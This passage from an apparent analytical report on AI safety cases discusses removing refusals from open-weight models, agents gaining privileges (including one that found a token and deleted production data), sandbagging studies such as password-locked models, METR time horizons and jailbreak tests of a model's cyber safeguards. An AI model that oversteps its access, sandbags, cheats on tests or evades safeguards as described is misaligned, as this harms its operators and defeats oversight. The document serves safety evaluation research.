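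*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier studies in which undoing refusal training took a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Some providers offer a fine-tuning service, which trains a hosted model further on a customer's data. A provider can detect an attempt to remove refusals through such a service and withdraw the resulting model, but nobody can do either once the weights are public.

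Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already trained. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories associated with safeguard removal on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies. The largest models may be harder to alter. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* says that one common technique is uncertain at that scale and can degrade the model.

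Training a model further on a harmful task may add skill as well as remove refusals. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two common elicitation methods that differ in this way. In one, evaluators prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version without refusals that they can reuse for many tests. In the other, they train the model on the specific dangerous task.

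Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the company's "High" capability threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) stresses that the company used its own advanced training software for this training. Few attackers had anything better at the time, so the result was reassuring about them, but it is less reassuring about later attackers, who will have the same weights and may have better methods.

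Customers of closed models have fewer options. Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that in November 2025, OpenAI offered fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when its leading model was GPT-5, and Anthropic offered it for the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

Copying the weights lets whoever has the copy make most of the other changes with no provider watching, though copying alone does not change what the model does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Keeping weights private may also help only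 for a limited time, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones.

A more drastic change among the six doesn't necessarily include the milder ones. A thief who steals the weights of the payments agent's model can retrain it at will but doesn't get the firm's production password. A manager who gives the agent that password doesn't change the model's refusals. A safety case that refers to "the worst case" should therefore list the changes it has combined.

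### Contextual, reachable and absolute capabilities

In all six cases a person makes the change. An agent can also change its own circumstances, and Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, offer a vocabulary for this. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as internet access or a program that runs its code. They then define three sets of capabilities:

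- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities include those, plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from its current position.
- Absolute capabilities are what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could obtain them.

A chatbot that its owner has saved to cold storage has only the absolute capability to chat, because somebody would have to load it first. In another of their examples, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can open an online calculator, so six-digit addition is reachable but not contextual. The deletion at PocketOS was also reachable but not contextual, because the agent could not delete the production volume with what its users had given it, but it could find a token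 that let it do so.

Absolute capabilities are too broad to use alone in a safety case, because the hypothetical affordances could include a finished script for the whole job. Specifying the affordances turns the claim back into one about a particular counterfactual ability.

Reachable capabilities are more useful because they depend on the agent's actual situation. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. It can do little with the terminal alone, but it may be able to persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet. They recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances. This would cover a manager who proposes giving the agent a password, but not an agent that finds one itself, because nobody would have made a proposal to trigger the audit.

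*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to act through those affordances. An agent that can read posts on a social media site but lacks permission to publish cannot post, and neither can an agent that has permission to publish but no access to the site. The payments agent likewise needs both a network connection and a password to use the production database. If the firm withholds both, a single mistake is not enough to expose the database.

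An agent can use some affordances to gain others. The playbook gives the example of an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and could use those abilities to raise its own privileges. It also advises accounting for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. An inventory of an agent's current access will therefore understate its reachable capabilities if it omits the people who can expand that access.

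### Training cost as a measure of distance

When an ability depends on a change to the weights, we can ask how large the change has to be. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computation needed to bring out an ability through fine-tuning might be a natural proxy for how hard it is to elicit, though they leave the idea for future work. The idea is attractive because it treats whether the original model had the ability as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question.

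Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why this matters for safety. An ability that a model has but doesn't show can look the same in tests as one that it lacks. But people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, whereas teaching a new one takes much more information. They measure that information as the excess description length, or EDL:

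*EDL = (e₁ − E) + (e₂ − E) + … + (eₙ − E)*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *e₁* to *eₙ* are the model's errors on each example just before it trains on that example, and *E* is the finished model's average error on new examples. Suppose the error starts at 3 bits and ends at 1 bit. If a single example causes the whole drop, the EDL is 2 bits. If the error falls steadily over a thousand examples, the EDL is about 1,000 bits.

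*Bits That Count* finds in experiments that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes takes only a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the change by how many of a model's weights the training adjusts. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. So a model can score poorly on a task even when a very small change to its weights would make it score well.

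The main weakness of measuring safety by the effort needed to remove the restrictions is that any measurement is only an upper bound, since somebody else may find an easier way. Papers that propose defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an assessment that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when outside teams attack them.

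The amount of retraining a model needs to gain an ability may not even be a fixed property of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models that appeared to resist more harmful fine-tuning than any earlier study had tried. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines those models and shows that two versions of a model can compute exactly the same function yet need different amounts of retraining. This complicates Harding and Sharadin's proposal, which identifies a model with the function it computes. By their definition, the two versions are the same model, so one model would need two different amounts of retraining to gain the same ability.

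The effort needed to bring out an ability in a small model may not predict the effort needed in a large one. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked examples brought out substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion weights, but little or none in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. A developer who tested only the small versions might overestimate how much work it would take to bring out the ability in the large one.

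Compute also leaves out much of what an attacker has to supply, including data and skill, and it doesn't measure how hard it is to get around restrictions outside the weights. The payments agent, for example, needs no training to use a password. Still, a rough figure is better than none. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would state the effort required to bypass a model's safety measures. To make this entry useful, developers should include who made the attempt, when, and with what budget. If a team succeeds for $300, we know the cost is at most $300, but if it fails, we know only that its own approach didn't work at that price.

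### When an agent can lift its own restrictions

The payments agent has no production password, but it might find one. A critic of the firm's safety case could argue as follows:

1. The agent can bring about condition C (it holds the production password).
2. In C, the agent can do X (erase the customer database).
3. So the agent can do X now.

The argument is persuasive, and its conclusion would have been correct in the PocketOS case. But each "can" involves a standard of reliability, a period of time and an assumption about what the agent knows, and the conclusion follows only if these are compatible from one "can" to the next.

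Reliability is the easiest to check. Suppose the agent finds a password in half of its runs and erases the database in half of the runs in which it has one, so it does both in a quarter of its runs. If "can" means succeeding at least half the time, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. The overall success rate falls further when an attack has more steps. If an attack has 32 steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 19% of the time.

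AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a 32-step cyberattack exercise on a simulated company network. The model reached step 17 on average and finished in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself "when directed to do so and given initial network access". This counterfactual claim is well worded because it names the condition. It leaves open whether the model could get initial access without help, which is the first premise of the critic's argument.

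A low success rate per attempt provides little assurance if the agent can keep trying unnoticed. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

Testing the premises separately shows where a route fails. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with models that interpret images and video. On tasks that called for reasoning, the models succeeded 41% of the time unaided and 72% when given correct answers to the earlier steps. The payments firm likewise needs to test its agent with and without the password, and the password it supplies in one test must be the same one the agent could obtain in the other. Otherwise, an evaluator might supply an administrator's password when the agent can reach only one that lets it read the database but not change it.

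The argument can also fail because of timing. The agent needs time to bring about C, and C has to last until it has done X. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to an agent that needs an hour to locate the database. The conclusion covers only what the agent can do "now", but a safety case should also cover what it could become able to do later. A tennis player whose racquet is at home can't serve now, but she can by this evening. The payments firm's safety case covers six months, so it has to address anything the agent could become able to do within three weeks.

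The agent must also be able to find the route. A language model can output any string, including any password. But there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible passwords of twenty letters and digits, so an agent that hasn't read the correct one somewhere has practically no chance of producing it. Typing the correct password is not practically available to the agent, although every keystroke is, in the terms that Harding and Sharadin borrow from Mandelkern and colleagues.

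But the agent doesn't need to know the whole route in advance. It only needs to be likely, at each point, to take the next step given what it has seen so far. Nobody had told the agent at PocketOS about the token, for example. If an evaluator asks an agent how it would get a password and receives no sensible plan, the agent might still come across a password while working.

Sometimes a person removes the restriction for the agent. The agent might truthfully report that it can't finish a repair without access to production, and a tired manager might grant it. To predict what will happen, we need to know only how often such requests succeed, even if we might blame the manager rather than the agent for what followed.

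Even if the agent could lift a restriction, a safety case can use that restriction to show that the agent cannot do X if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to lift it and then do X during the period the case covers. The estimate of that probability must account for all the access the agent has or could get by searching or asking, and the worse the harm, the lower the probability must be. If the probability is too high, X is part of the agent's present ability, because the agent can do it without anyone changing the deployment. The firm should then base its claim on a restriction that the agent can't lift and that prevents an earlier step towards X, such as a block on reading files outside the project folder.

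A restriction that the agent can lift only slowly or conspicuously may still be worth having, because it gives people time to step in. The firm should then claim that the restriction delays the agent, not that the agent is unable to lift it, and show that somebody would notice and act before the delay ran out. If the firm is confident only because the agent has never looked for passwords, it is making a claim about the agent's propensity, which is Sharkey and colleagues' term for a tendency to behave in one way rather than another. To support that claim, the firm would need to observe what the agent does when a password is within reach.

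## Measuring what a model can do without the restrictions

Even with the payments agent's filters switched off, its test score may fall well short of what the model could do, because the model may refuse, misread the instructions, give up early or do badly on purpose. Elicitation means removing such obstacles so that the score comes close to the model's best performance. Evaluators usually try easy changes before more demanding ones, and OpenAI's 2025 study of its open-weight model gpt-oss covered the full range.

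### Four steps of elicitation

Measurement usually begins with a version of the model that does not refuse. Wallace and colleagues made one with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. They also checked that the model still did well on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Clumsy retraining can damage a model, and an evaluator might then mistake the damage for a lack of ability.

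The next step is to improve the prompts and tools. For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and they credit most of its gains there to searching and to no longer refusing requests. Searching hardly helped in cybersecurity. The model didn't search in 74% of attempts, and its searches found something useful in only 4%.

Evaluators also have to read what the model did, because the reason for a failure matters. In the cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues saw the model fail mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Better scaffolding might fix some of these general mistakes, so the low scores are weaker evidence about the model's knowledge of security than they appear to be. In the hardest exercises, which simulated whole networks, every model scored zero unless the evaluators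 supplied hints, which an attacker who already knows part of the route can also supply.

Evaluators can then use more computing power on each problem. They can put a question to several copies of the model and take the most common answer, which did not improve results on the biology questions. They can have the model propose several next actions and choose the best, which helped a little in cybersecurity. They can also let the model try repeatedly, which Wallace and colleagues tested on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They point out that a well-funded attacker could afford this when searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but that needing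 so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The most expensive step is fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 easier challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. For biology, they combined public and private question sets with one they made. In that set, o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model, had inserted errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.

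The cybersecurity training raised the score on professional challenges by no more than the margin of error, and none of the other methods tested added more than four percentage points. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse than o3 on the others. The fine-tuned model was also worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

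### Why failures prove less than successes

If a model erases a replica database in a test, it can do so under those conditions, even if it fails in later tests. But a failure has many possible explanations, and each elicitation step addresses only some of them. For example, an evaluator who has removed the model's refusals still doesn't know whether a better tool would have helped.

Successes need checking too, because a model may get the right result without using the skill being tested. Solutions to many capture-the-flag challenges are on the internet, and a model that copied one would show that it could search the web, but perhaps little else. Wallace and colleagues therefore blocked the sites that carried solutions, along with nearly all pages that named the challenge or contained its hidden text.

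The evidence from failures also depends on how many there were. Suppose that an agent makes 60 independent attempts to erase a replica database and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce so long a run of failures only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

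With 60 failures, *p* is about 4.9%, and with 300 it is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers. The last column of the table gives the number of further attempts needed for at least an even chance of one success, if the true rate were equal to the limit.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Further attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
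| 60 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 70 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 695 |

These limits are loose compared with what a safety case may need. Clymer and colleagues mention keeping the probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over a whole deployment window. If the payments agent does 1,000 jobs in six months and could erase the database during any of them, its success rate per job has to be below about one in a million. An evaluator would need about three million failures in a row to establish that by testing alone, so the firm has to rely partly on other evidence, such as the agent not having the production password.

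The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 60 attempts were ten runs on each of six tasks. If the model always fails or always succeeds on a given task, the evaluators have only six independent results, and the limit on its success rate across tasks of that kind rises from 4.9% to 39%. Real results usually fall between these extremes, so a report should give the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

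A more serious gap is that the limit applies only to the set-up that produced the failures. However many trials fail, the limit doesn't cover improvements in elicitation that nobody has tried yet. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Five hundred more refusals would have pushed the calculated limit close to zero. That limit would have been correct for a model that refuses, but after the retraining, the model scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20%.

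### When a model does badly on purpose

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is hard to detect because the model's real ability may be unknown. Evaluators run the test to measure that ability, so they may have nothing to compare the result with.

Researchers have got round this by building models whose hidden ability they know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a certain string of text. The researchers can include this password to see what the model can really do, then leave it out and test whether an evaluator who doesn't know it can recover the same performance. Hofstätter and colleagues, and Tice and colleagues, later did similar work.

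In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned the method into a contest between two teams. The red team, playing a developer with something to hide, prepared two models that sandbagged and three that were honest. It also gave some of the models odd habits to mislead the blue team, which played the evaluators. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 with training allowed.

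The red team made its sandbagging models by training a version of Llama with 70 billion weights to imitate a version with 8 billion. One of them, called Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task. Asked how many musical instruments were in a list, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and answered 8 without it. Its working for the wrong answer looked like an honest mistake by a small model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, and its "password" was the indentation of the text that described its tools. Oak did poor work when the text was indented by four spaces, the usual format, and good work when it was indented by two.

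Without training the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models, including a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, and wrote that only Cedar, which was holding back, should be deployed. The team had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, including Bible verses. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did when the prompt changed, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been holding back.

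The team had better evidence from probes but didn't trust it. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the team had trained them to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. They gave high readings on Cedar across many tasks. But they also gave high readings when a model used double negatives, a habit the red team had instilled in Oak and one of the honest models to trigger those readings.

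Training was far more effective. The blue team trained Cedar repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem, a method Greenblatt and colleagues had used earlier. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time before it could try this on Oak, but a later check showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Even with training, the team classified only two of five models correctly, partly because a demonstration sometimes improved an honest model too.

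Training can also exaggerate how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain from training was probably not recovered ability. Training also brought most of the models close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Overestimates like these are a problem for someone trying to catch a dishonest model, but they matter less in a safety case, where the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the model's ability.

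Taylor and colleagues also tried training that only removed refusals, and it recovered nothing from either sandbagging model. Evaluators who stop at the "helpful-only" version may therefore miss a hidden ability. Training on a different task worked for Cedar but not for Oak, so evaluators may need a correct demonstration of the dangerous task itself, which is a problem if no person or model available to them can do it.

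These results may overstate how well training can restore a model's performance. As Taylor and colleagues say, a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms for its own reasons and might adapt its behaviour to resist the training. The results may also understate how easily evaluators can detect sandbagging, since a model that reasons in writing about how to underperform would leave evidence that Cedar did not. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often evaluators would succeed.

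Work in 2026 has not removed the difficulty. In *Propensities Please*, the prompt led a version of Kimi K2.6 to expect retraining if it scored too well. The researchers counted a wrong answer as sandbagging only if another model judged the error deliberate after reading the whole transcript, including the reasoning. This avoids counting honest mistakes as sandbagging, but it cannot detect sandbagging that leaves no sign in the transcript. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) instead intervenes on attention heads, the network components that relate one part of a text to another, to elicit capability the model is hiding. It also cites a study by Natarajan and colleagues in which probes worked differently from model to model and generalised poorly from one kind of deception to another.

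METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model gave METR further confidence in its results. An outside tester with only the public product has neither kind of evidence, and both can mislead, since the model may not reason openly and the company's answers may be inaccurate.

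### METR's time horizons

Most tests report the percentage of tasks a model solves, which is hard to relate to anything outside the test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret, the 50% time horizon. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

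To find it, METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

*log-odds of success = b × (log H − log t)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and *H* is the horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon would therefore be expected to fail about half of ten-hour tasks, and it may still complete some longer ones. When a single success is enough to cause harm, the longer tasks that a model occasionally completes may matter more than its horizon.

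*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software work. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

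The same progress makes the models harder to measure. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, so a model that solves nearly all of them could be slightly or far better than the test requires. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or longer, which was soon too few. Claude Opus 4.6 came out shortly afterwards with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March thought this much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the prediction, but it comes from harder tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

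Long tasks are also hard to time. METR has to find skilled people willing to work for days on each one, and for some tasks it can only guess how long a person would need. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, tested how much the results depend on these human times. Treating the times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than any one model's horizon, which is the figure a safety case needs if it claims that a model is still below some level.

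Equal ratios on METR's scale may not be equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

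Some work has no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR placed newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But such judgements need expert readers, who are slow and may disagree, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A developer arguing that a model cannot do open-ended research will have much weaker evidence than one arguing about code that can be tested by running it.

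### How much elicitation is enough

An evaluator can always try one more prompt or train for another week, so she needs a reason to stop. One proposal is to match the effort that a realistic adversary could manage. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, saying that tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong software for reinforcement learning, the means to collect data on harmful tasks, and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They also assumed that it could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which makes sense because anyone who could would have little use for gpt-oss.

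The alternative is to measure the most that anyone could get the model to do. A developer who describes a realistic adversary has to guess what unknown people can do, and if the guess is too low, the measured ability will be too low. Wallace and colleagues list ways in which their own attempt to reach the maximum may have fallen short. Their training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolding, although other researchers had obtained better results from set-ups in which one agent delegates work to others. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and doing so might have added knowledge that later training could not.

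But "the best that anyone could do" has no natural limit. With enough data and computing power, someone could teach a weak model a great deal that it doesn't know, and its score would then reflect the teaching more than the model's original ability. So even the stricter standard needs a stated budget for data and computing power, and the disagreement is about how large that budget should be and whose methods testers should use.

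OpenAI's study combined the two standards by giving a limited adversary the company's own best training methods. This seems a sensible way to allow for error when the concern is misuse, since whoever wants the harmful result has to do the elicitation and pay for it.

If a model sandbags, meaning that it hides an ability during a test, it could use that ability in deployment without any help, so an outside attacker's budget is irrelevant. The evaluators have to elicit everything the model could do unaided, and they should say so if they can't tell whether they have succeeded. An ordinary product may have no adversary, but the payments firm's own engineers will keep improving the agent's prompts and tools so that it repairs software better. Some of those changes will also make it better at erasing databases, so the engineers will have elicited that ability without meaning to.

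Whichever standard evaluators choose, they can tolerate some error in elicitation only if the result is well below the threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* therefore says that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold. For gpt-oss, the margin in cybersecurity looked large. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on the outside tests, so the conclusion that it was below the threshold depends on how large o3's margin was.

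### How long a result stays valid

A new model needs a new test, because a result applies only to the weights that produced it. Users of a hosted model may not notice when the provider changes the weights. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continues, the time horizon of the best public models will roughly triple in the six months covered by the payments firm's safety case. The provider could make the original measurements useless by moving the firm's agent to its latest model halfway through that period, even if the firm changes nothing.

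Even if a model's weights stay the same, its failure on a task becomes weaker evidence over time that it can't do the task, while a success remains valid. Scaffolding improves, computing power gets cheaper, and researchers find better ways to fine-tune. Newer models can also write better demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues needed only one transcript from a stronger model to restore Cedar's performance, and each new release may provide correct transcripts of tasks that no earlier model could do.

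How long a test result for a model without restrictions stays valid depends on discoveries that haven't happened yet, so nobody can give it a fixed expiry date. A developer can instead record the test's date, methods and budget, and name the events that would require another test, such as a new agent framework or a published method that raises scores on similar models. For a hosted model, the developer can repeat the test and restore restrictions if the score has risen. For gpt-oss, a later test could only warn people, because OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights.

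## Measuring what the system can do as deployed

A developer who adds restrictions because a model's unrestricted score has risen still has to check whether the restrictions work. The direct way is an end-to-end test, in which evaluators run the whole deployed system, try to cause the harm, and count how often they succeed. The result measures what the system can do now and holds only for a deployment that matches the test.

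### What an end-to-end test has to reproduce

The payments firm can't risk its real customer database, so it has to test the agent on a replica. The replica needs the same tools, the same filters at the same settings, and the same permissions, including those nobody meant to grant. A test of the PocketOS agent on a freshly installed machine would have missed the token that let it delete production data.

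A system's instructions can matter as much as its permissions. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, evaluators ran long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5 responded appropriately from start to finish in 58% of them when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions an operator puts before a user's first message), and in 96% with the near-final prompt for Anthropic's own Claude.ai app. The margins of error were 14 and 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A company that builds its own product on Fable 5 can't rely on the higher figure unless it writes similar instructions.

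Testers also have to behave like the people who will use the system. If the public can access it, that includes people with bad intentions.

Human reviewers are probably the hardest part to reproduce in a test. Engineers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, and if every fifth change is destructive, they will soon expect one. The payments firm would learn more by planting a few destructive changes in the normal queue over several weeks, including at night and before deadlines. It would need a separate block after review to stop any planted change that gets approved from reaching production.

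How people respond to alarms is also part of the system. AISI tested Mythos 5 on simulated company networks that recorded detections, but nobody acted on them. Such networks are suitable for testing what the model can do, but results from them may overstate what an attacker could achieve against a company whose security staff respond.

Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards on tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the model was stopped by the safeguards rather than by a lack of ability.

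### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which was at first available only to vetted partners who defend important software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough to release this class of model publicly.

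Fable 5's main cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model for examination. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The safeguard masks the model's cyber abilities without changing its weights.

When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the response depends on how the customer reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Through the API, the default is a refusal, but developers can switch on the fallback. "Fable 5 with its safeguards" therefore covers at least two systems with different present abilities.

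Anthropic reported in its launch post that the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. Customers can use the 5% figure to estimate how often the safeguards will interrupt them. Some of those interruptions will be over harmless requests, because Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the safeguards missed, and any they missed would have gone to the full model.

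### Cyber results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic measured the model's cyber ability by running Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. The table compares it with Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable 5's safeguards block a request.

| Evaluation | Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | Average stages reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
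| Firefox 147: turn known crashes into working exploits | Trials with a full exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software | Targets on which it got well beyond a crash | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: reproduce known flaws from a description | Tasks solved at the first attempt | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5 on these tests. It argued that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the safeguards fire consistently and Opus 4.8 then takes over. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The launch post also reports that Fable 5 made no progress in a mode that blocks requests without falling back to Opus 4.8.

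That last result is easy to misunderstand because someone who uses Fable 5 in an Anthropic app gets Opus 4.8's help after a block. How much ability the fallback removes therefore depends on the gap between the two models. On the Firefox test the gap is tenfold, so the fallback removes most of the ability, but on CyberGym the gap is less than six points. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards, which could lower the real figures further, but measuring by how much would require an end-to-end run with the fallback switched on.

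The three unflagged runs out of 410 on ExploitBench give a miss rate of 0.7%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.9%, at 95% confidence. They probably weren't independent, because they covered only 41 flaws with ten runs each. Anthropic also doesn't report how far the model got in the three unflagged runs, which we would need to know to estimate the harm.

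A more important limit is that the evaluations in Anthropic's launch post "did not involve attempts to evade safeguards". They show what happens when somebody asks for a cyberattack openly, which a real attacker would have good reason to avoid.

### Tests by people trying to get through

Anthropic and several outside groups also tested the safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, and only two attempts succeeded on single tasks. A smaller private competition received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

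AISI got further in less time. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked for single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and warned that these results were interim.

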